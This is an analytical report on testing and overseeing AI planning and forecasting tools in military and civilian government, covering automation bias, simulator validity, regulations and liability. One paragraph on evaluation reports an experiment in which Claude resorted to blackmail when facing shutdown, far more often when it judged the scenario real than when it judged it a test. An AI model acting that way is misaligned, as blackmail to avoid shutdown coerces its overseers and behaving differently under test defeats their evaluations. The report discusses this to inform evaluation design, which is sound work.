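A planning model can be wrong about many details and still help a commander if it ranks the options correctly. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested this with OneLife, a system that learns the rules of a survival game called Crafter. A program explores the game for a single life, until it dies. A language model then writes possible rules as code, such as "mining stone requires a pickaxe", and the system gives more weight to rules that fit what happened.

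The researchers wrote two plans for each of three tasks and ran every plan ten times, both in the learned model and in the real game:

| Task and measure | Plan | Real game | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight zombies (damage per second) | Make a sword first | 2.0 | 2.03 |
| | Fight at once | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| Mine stone (stones collected) | Make a pickaxe first | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| | Mine at once | 0.0 | 0.0 |
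| Make swords (swords made) | Reuse one table | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| | Build a new table each time | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The model scored the right plan higher every time. Luck would produce this result one time in eight, but the scores on two tasks were almost exact, which makes luck unlikely. For the zombies, however, the model put the advantage of making a sword at 0.36, when it was really 1.0. If making the sword had a drawback that lowered its score by 0.5, it would still be the better plan, but the model would give a higher score to fighting immediately.

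The plans in each pair were also very different. In a separate test, the model had to pick the true next state of the game from 7 to 11 candidates. It gave the highest probability to the right one only 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for guessing. A model this unreliable about single steps might do much worse at choosing between similar plans, which is the choice commanders find hard. Testers could check this by including pairs of plans with similar real results.

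Khan and colleagues could at least compare their model with the real game. Developers of military systems often have only a simulator, so they both train and test a planner in it. Suppose the simulator leaves out mud, so that any number of trucks can cross a ford. The planner learns to send 60 trucks together because that is fastest. It will succeed in every test, even on maps it has never seen, because those maps have no mud either. A more careful planner that sends the trucks in groups of 20 will get a lower score because it is slower.

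Testing the plan in a second simulator, built by people who used different data and assumptions, can reveal the mistake. If a plan that always wins in one simulator usually loses in the other, its success depends on something the two treat differently, which the staff can then identify. If it wins in both, both teams may still have overlooked mud. In this example, sending a soldier to dig and check the ground would be a better test than running a third simulator.

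### AI forecasters

In a forecasting tournament, all competitors answer the same questions about the future. Organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known, often with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

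AI systems have become strong competitors. In 2026 one of them won a Metaculus Cup, a contest on current events run by the forecasting website Metaculus. The site also runs tournaments just for AI systems. After the one in autumn 2025, Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that when everyone uses frontier models, the software that developers build around the model makes a much larger difference. (A survey can't show that the losers would have won by copying the winners' software, since the winners may also have been better developers.)

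Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions in ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasters, have been settled, mostly those with the shortest time horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in stressing the limits of such tests. Still, a staff planning a six-month campaign needs evidence about longer horizons.

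Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a model about events that have already happened, but the model may have access to the answers, a problem called leakage. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues) reduces this risk by giving AI forecasters 1,417 past questions and a frozen collection of 15 million documents to search instead of the live web. With so many questions, researchers can detect differences of just 0.004 in the Brier score. Freezing the documents doesn't help if the model learned the outcome in training, so testers also need to use events that happened after its training data ends, which excludes most of military history.

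A forecaster who wins every tournament may still give bad advice about actions, because of the same confounding as in the patrol records. Suppose forecasters in a contest estimate how likely war is if a country mobilises and if it does not, and that governments mobilise in every crisis and at no other time. In a crisis, the risk of war is 80% without mobilisation and 60% with it, and in calm times it is 5%. The accurate forecasts are therefore 60% with mobilisation and 5% without. A minister who compared them would conclude that mobilising makes war far more likely, when in a crisis it lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. Scoring the forecasts would not correct this mistake, because both are accurate.

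*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) directly scores forecasts about actions using Freeciv, a computer game about rival civilisations. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and predict what will happen up to 210 turns later. The researchers can also copy a saved game, make one change, such as turning a civilisation into a republic or giving it 500 gold, and continue the game to see what follows.

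Nine models scored between 0.220 and 0.313 on ordinary yes-or-no questions, where lower is better, so the best was only modestly better than answering 50% every time. On average, every model's forecasts of the altered games improved when the researchers told it about the change. But in one pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.360 on those about the switch to a republic, much worse than answering 50%. Adding an irrelevant condition to the ordinary questions left the score almost unchanged, at 0.165, so the conditional wording doesn't seem to be the cause.

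Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations, and newer models may do better. The game's opponents also follow fixed rules, which should make them easier to predict than people. A related paper, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), uses the same game to argue that more capable models can make worse forecasts when war or conquest interrupts a trend. Planners need forecasts most at such moments.

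### The human baseline

Defenders of planning models can fairly reply that human planners have no data on untried plans either. An officer who has never seen 60 trucks cross a ford at night must also guess how the crossing will go, and usually keeps no record of how often such guesses were right.

Research on human forecasters supports this defence up to a point. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock accepts, as a more or less accurate summary of his work, that the average expert would struggle to outperform an attentive reader of the *New York Times*. But some groups forecast much better than others. *ACE Forecasting* reports that in an IARPA competition, one team, the Good Judgment Project, beat the benchmark by about 70% after two years, more than the other four teams' improvements combined. A model that outperforms an average officer might therefore still forecast less accurately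 than a well-run team.

IARPA reports that a later programme on hybrid forecasting, which combines people and machines, raised accuracy by 10% over a human-only baseline. A headquarters choosing a method should include both a hybrid and a simple rule, such as "expect what happened last time", in its tests. If the simple rule does as well as the model, the headquarters can avoid paying for the model.

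A fair comparison gives people and models the same information and the same deadline, and records both sets of predictions before anyone knows the outcome. In a pilot by Lee and colleagues, ten untrained volunteers forecast the Freeciv games, and as a group they did about as well as someone who gave every answer equal probability. That was a reasonable trial run for a study, but beating those ten people would be little evidence of a model's value to a general staff. The testers should also choose the cases, because a vendor will prefer cases on which its product does well.

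The comparison has to be large as well. If plans made by people succeed 50% of the time and plans made with a model succeed 60% of the time, testers would need nearly 400 plans of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An army won't fight enough battles for such a test, but it may well send out 800 convoys. Whenever the officers and the model recommend different roads and neither road looks clearly more dangerous, the headquarters can toss a coin to decide which advice to follow. Over time, the results would show which gives better advice when they disagree.

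## Who oversees these systems, and what do the rules miss?

A forecast has no effect until somebody acts on it, so the first check on a planning model is the person who reads its output. That person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, or to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it.

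Deferring to automated systems and rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, after their automated tracking and identification systems failed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that the crews' established practice was to default to the automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

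### How people respond to a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft in an imagined military scenario and could change their answers after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Giving up a right answer because of the algorithm's bad advice shows automation bias, while ignoring its good advice may show aversion to algorithms.

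People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. The researchers' explanation is that people who know a little become confident without learning where the technology fails. The difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and found that the cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Military education may explain this, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and the comparison group had answered at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot.

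Neither experiment tested forecasts of an action's consequences. An operator who mistakes a hostile aircraft for a friendly one, or the reverse, will often find out, but an officer who follows a bad forecast may never learn that another plan would have worked better. Experience therefore does little to correct misplaced trust in forecasts.

A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. If a planning tool gets fuel and distances right every day for six months, staff may come to trust its forecasts of the enemy's response just as much, although those forecasts rest on far weaker evidence.

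*AI for Military Decision-Making*, a 2025 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends clear limits on what each system is used for and training for the people who use it. Training is more useful if it includes cases in which the tool is wrong, because officers who have only seen it succeed have no practice in overruling it.

### What a ranked list leaves out

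Even a careful officer can't question what the screen doesn't show. Take the plans to bomb the bridge or the depot, whose scores added 20 tonnes to the enemy's daily supplies for each aircraft lost. Lower is better, so a program would display:

1. Bridge plan: 330
2. Depot plan: 370

The objective is hidden, because the list doesn't show the exchange rate between tonnes and aircraft, and a different rate could reverse the order.

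The list also hides an assumption, namely that the enemy has no pontoons. Suppose pontoons would let another 200 tonnes a day across after the bridge is gone, and let q be the probability that the enemy has them. The bridge plan's expected score is then

330 + 200q

which equals 370 when q is 20%. A commander who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of pontoons should choose the depot, but nothing on the screen raises the subject.

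Finally, the program may have discarded a better option. Perhaps waiting two days for new photographs would have scored 300, but someone had set a rule that every plan must begin within 24 hours. The commander might have been willing to change that rule.

In a few extra lines, the program could report the exchange rate, the value of q at which the ranking changes, and the best rejected plan with the reason for rejecting it. It should also give a margin of error, because the gap of 40 means little if each score could be off by 100. Zhang and colleagues warn that simulations can make uncertain forecasts look more precise than they are.

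### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN exclusive by Lillis and Cohen (2026). Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely.

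Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that a chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's manifest into the chatbot, which combined public sources with classified signals intelligence to reach the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders are used to treating as reliable.

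These accounts all come from CNN's story, which relies on four anonymous sources. One of them said the report "almost started a war". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

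The chatbot was wrong about the ship's cargo, a present fact, rather than about the consequences of boarding. Officials could find the mistake by checking the original intelligence. If a planning model had wrongly predicted that China would tolerate the boarding, they would have had no manifest to check the prediction against. Officials needed to know both what the ship carried and how China would react, and an error about either could have caused a crisis.

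The second use of AI may have been as dangerous as the first. An officer might have asked where the finding came from if it had arrived as a chatbot's reply, but the standard format hid its origin. The same could happen if a staff officer pastes a language model's improvised forecast into a briefing.

Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. This seems to conflict with the West Point result, but the cadets were taking a 12-minute survey, with no superior waiting for an answer. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that AI is putting analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. Someone with good judgement about AI may still skip a check when there is no time for it.

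### Rules for armed forces

The oldest relevant rule, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), requires planners to predict the consequences of an attack. An attack is illegal if the civilian harm it "may be expected" to cause would be excessive compared with the direct military advantage its planners anticipate. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that disproportionate attacks are unlawful. A commander who uses a planning model to estimate the harm and the advantage is therefore using it to carry out a legal duty.

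The rule applies whatever tool produced the estimate, but it sets no standard for the tool's accuracy. In its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. The rule also covers only attacks, so it would not govern a forecast of how China would react to the boarding of a ship.

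The January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some of these weapons also need approval from senior officials. A program that recommends bombing a bridge is not a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it, even if the commander approves every recommendation within seconds.

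Instruction 5000.61, which the Pentagon reissued in 2024, comes closest to what planners need. It requires three steps for models and simulations that support the department's decisions. Verification checks that a program does what its designers intended. Validation checks that it represents the real world accurately enough for a stated use. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept it for that use. A simulator accredited for training truck drivers would need a new accreditation before a headquarters used it to choose between the bridge and the depot.

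That is a good rule, and it covers planning tools. But an official can accredit a simulator on weak evidence, and for many war plans no better evidence exists. People also don't naturally think of a chatbot as a simulator, but an officer who asks one what will happen after a strike is using it as a planning model, probably without anyone having accredited it for that purpose.

Manual 5000.101 governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the Pentagon buys through its normal acquisition process. According to Tran, the manual requires testers to evaluate a system under adversarial conditions but doesn't address whether the simulation in which the system learned is trustworthy. The manual can therefore apply to a planning tool without covering the simulation, which affects the tool's forecasts most. A companion manual, 5000.102, covers the validation of simulations, but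 only those that testers use in operational and live-fire tests.

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. The declaration is voluntary. It covers decision-support tools as well as weapons, and urges states to train the people who use or approve AI so as to reduce automation bias. A May 2025 draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, tells states to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as far as possible, but it is about weapons rather than decision-support tools.

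The UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239 on military AI in December 2024. It affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system, wording broad enough to include planning tools. A follow-up resolution a year later arranged for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Neither resolution binds states or sets a test that forecasts must pass.

American staff work under several rules with different purposes. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and that no single standard exists for verifying the tools' output. According to Outlook India, a source familiar with military policy complained of "no real guidance" about how human supervision is supposed to keep AI-assisted targeting from killing civilians. Officers told to supervise a tool therefore still have to work out what to check.

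### Rules for civilian agencies

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a city bought a military evacuation planner for its fire service, the exclusion would not cover that use. The Act's strictest duties would then apply only if the use was on its high-risk list, which includes deciding who gets public benefits and dispatching emergency services.

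Those duties, which have not yet taken effect, include automatic logs, accuracy requirements and human oversight. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias. But the list of high-risk systems mainly covers decisions about individuals and safety functions, so a model that compares national tax policies can fall outside it even though it can affect millions of people.

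In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (2025) sets rules for how civilian federal agencies use AI. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, get an independent review of that assessment, monitor the results and train the operators. National security systems are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive some requirements.

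An agency could plausibly argue that a forecast was only one input among many, so it was not a principal basis for the decision. Another gap is that both the memorandum and the EU Act exclude programs that only follow rules people have written. A hand-written tax simulator can therefore be exempt from requirements that would apply to a learned one making the same mistake.

British guidance on checking analysis applies whether the analysis comes from a spreadsheet or a neural network. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled its award of the West Coast rail franchise after finding errors in its financial modelling, including the treatment of inflation. A Treasury review by Nicholas Macpherson then recommended that every model critical to a department's business have a named senior owner. The Treasury's Aqua Book (2015) sets out how officials should check analysis and explain its uncertainty.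 It is guidance rather than law, so it depends on senior officials asking for the checks and allowing time for them.

### Is the simulated world right?

Zhang and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), argue that rules for language models deal mainly with what a system produces, while rules for AI agents deal with what they may do and who supervises them. World models also raise the question of whether the learned environment is valid for its intended use. If it is wrong, the error can carry over to every system that trains in it and every decision based on it.

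A planning program trained in the simulator without mud could stay within its authority, get a human signature for each order and keep perfect records, and still send 60 trucks into a ford they can't cross. The mistake is in the simulator's model of the river, which the officer doesn't check when signing off on the plan.

Tran finds a similar gap in civilian guidance. A risk profile for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, covers privacy, information security and the supply chain, but it is designed mainly for language models rather than world models that guide decisions.

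HAI has received money from several companies that the brief mentions, including Nvidia and Google. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs World Labs, which sells world models. The brief discloses these ties and states that its writers kept full control of the content. These interests matter when judging the brief's claim that American leadership in world models is an urgent priority. Its call for independent evaluation is less suspect, because evaluation would burden the same companies.

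The claim that the rules have a gap is convincing for learned world models. Under Instruction 5000.61, the Pentagon has long required simulators in general to be validated, but it lacks a way to carry out such a requirement for a learned model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. A new law requiring valid simulations would still leave officials without a test for learned models.

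### Would the proposed remedies help?

Independent evaluation is the most common proposal. Zhang and colleagues want both the people who run the tests and the people who choose the test conditions to be independent. Suppose a route planner is right about 95% of dry roads and 40% of muddy ones. An honest outside evaluator who tests it only on dry roads chosen by the vendor will report 95% accuracy.

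The Pentagon already has an independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Tran identifies as the main authority under Manual 5000.101. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half. An independent evaluator also needs staff who understand the tool and have time to look for its weak points.

Language models may also behave differently when they conclude they are being tested, which complicates tests of tools built on them. Tran cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, facing a shutdown, resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded the scenario was real, but 6.5% when it concluded it was a test. The experiment concerned misconduct rather than forecasting, and newer models may behave differently. Still, evaluators would be wise to make some tests look like ordinary staff work.

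An agency may also be unable to test a product without the vendor's simulator, since that simulator often depends on private details of the product's sensors and known faults. Zhang and colleagues warn that the agency then relies on one company to both build and vouch for the system. They want agencies to be able to inspect such simulators and to combine them with real-world tests.

An evaluator who can run the simulator can add pontoons, remove an airfield or double the enemy's missiles and see whether the forecasts change sensibly, even though inspection wouldn't make a neural network readable. The best time to demand this access is before signing the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

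An agency grows more dependent on a vendor as it uses the vendor's system, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it can gradually lose the ability to do the work without that system. Replacing the system can also set staff back. When the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within six months, any staff who had learned where Claude's answers tended to fail would have had to start again with another model. A headquarters that regularly plans some operations without the tool would at least keep its own skills and have something to compare the forecasts with.

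Keeping logs requires fewer resources. Zhang and colleagues propose a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. For a planning tool, the record should also include the objective, the main assumptions, the rejected plans and the predicted result with its probability. If the intelligence report on the Chinese ship had carried such a record, a reader could have seen at once that the claim about the cargo came from a chatbot. However, readers can't tell from a log whether an assumption is true, and the log would be valuable to spies.

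The logs can also be used to score forecasts after the event. Suppose a tool gives each of 20 plans a 90% chance of success, and only 14 succeed. If the 90% estimates were right, 14 or fewer plans would succeed only about 1% of the time, so even a small headquarters could detect serious overconfidence within a year. The score would cover only the plans that commanders chose. It would also require a definition of success written in advance, because otherwise the staff could call almost any result a success.

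The remaining proposal is to limit what people may use a tool for. Zhang and colleagues want safeguards to depend on how and where people use a system rather than on its type, because the types of system are merging. A headquarters might let a language model suggest enemy moves for the staff to consider, but forbid anyone to cite its estimates of how likely those moves are. It might let staff use a supply model for convoys of up to 20 trucks and have the software show a warning instead of an estimate for larger ones. Written rules alone are weak, since an officer in a hurry can open a general-purpose chatbot. Limits built into the software work only if it recognises requests outside them.

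### Speed, secrecy and cost

Supporters of rapid adoption argue that checks can also lead to deaths. A headquarters that spends an hour validating a forecast may miss the launcher it wanted to destroy, and a less scrupulous enemy won't wait. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give the department's three million personnel access to leading models, and he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

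These systems do speed up work. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

These figures also suggest that there is time for people to check the systems' output. If the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day in the war with Iran, as estimated, reviewing each for an hour would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. That is six times the size of the Maven team but only about a sixteenth of the old cell. An hour might still be too long for a moving target. It is much easier to justify for a bridge, or for the war plans that Thunderforge is meant to help write, which take months or years.

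Secrecy is a stronger reason not to publish test results than not to test at all. If the Pentagon announced that its model predicts night convoys badly, an enemy would know when to attack. Evaluators with security clearances can report such weaknesses to commanders and the relevant committees of Congress without telling anyone else. Keeping the results secret unavoidably means that the public has to trust people whose work it can't check.

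Fully validating every spreadsheet would waste money. Zhang and colleagues think a rigid rulebook would be premature, and want the strictest checks for systems closest to physical action or safety-critical simulation. For planning tools, it would also make sense to consider whether people can undo the decision, because the next delivery can correct a bad forecast about spare parts but nothing can reverse a missile strike.

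### Who answers for a wrong forecast?

Under the law of armed conflict, the people who plan, order or carry out an attack remain responsible for it even if they relied on a machine, which can't be tried. Their state may also owe compensation for violations. But commanders' decisions are judged by what they could reasonably have known at the time, so acting on a wrong forecast isn't automatically a crime.

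The German general Lothar Rendulic benefited from this principle. Retreating through northern Norway in 1944, he expected Soviet troops to follow and ordered the destruction of houses across Finnmark. The pursuit he feared didn't come. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction had been unnecessary in hindsight, but acquitted him on that charge because the danger had seemed urgent to him at the time. (It convicted him of other crimes.)

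A commander who relied on an AI forecast could offer a similar defence. It would be stronger if records showed that the headquarters had tested the tool for that kind of operation and found it accurate, and weaker if they showed an on-screen warning that the plan was outside the tool's data. Zhang and colleagues ask questions like these about liability in general, such as whether the user applied a system outside the setting it was tested in, and whether the operator knew enough to overrule it. These questions are hard to answer if the headquarters keeps no records, and some of the people involved may benefit from that.

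Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. If so, the senior officials who decided how many checkers to employ share responsibility with the command.

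Vendors are harder to hold liable. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. A company that knew its simulator left out mud and didn't tell the government might lose this protection. The case concerned a helicopter's escape hatch, and it's unclear how courts would apply it to a learned model with faults its developer hadn't found. A buyer can reduce the uncertainty by requiring the contract to list the conditions in which the vendor has tested the model.

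In civilian government, Britain names a senior owner for each important model, which gives ministers and auditors someone to question. The owner can be held responsible for whether anyone checked the model and told the minister about its limits, but the minister is still accountable for choosing the policy.
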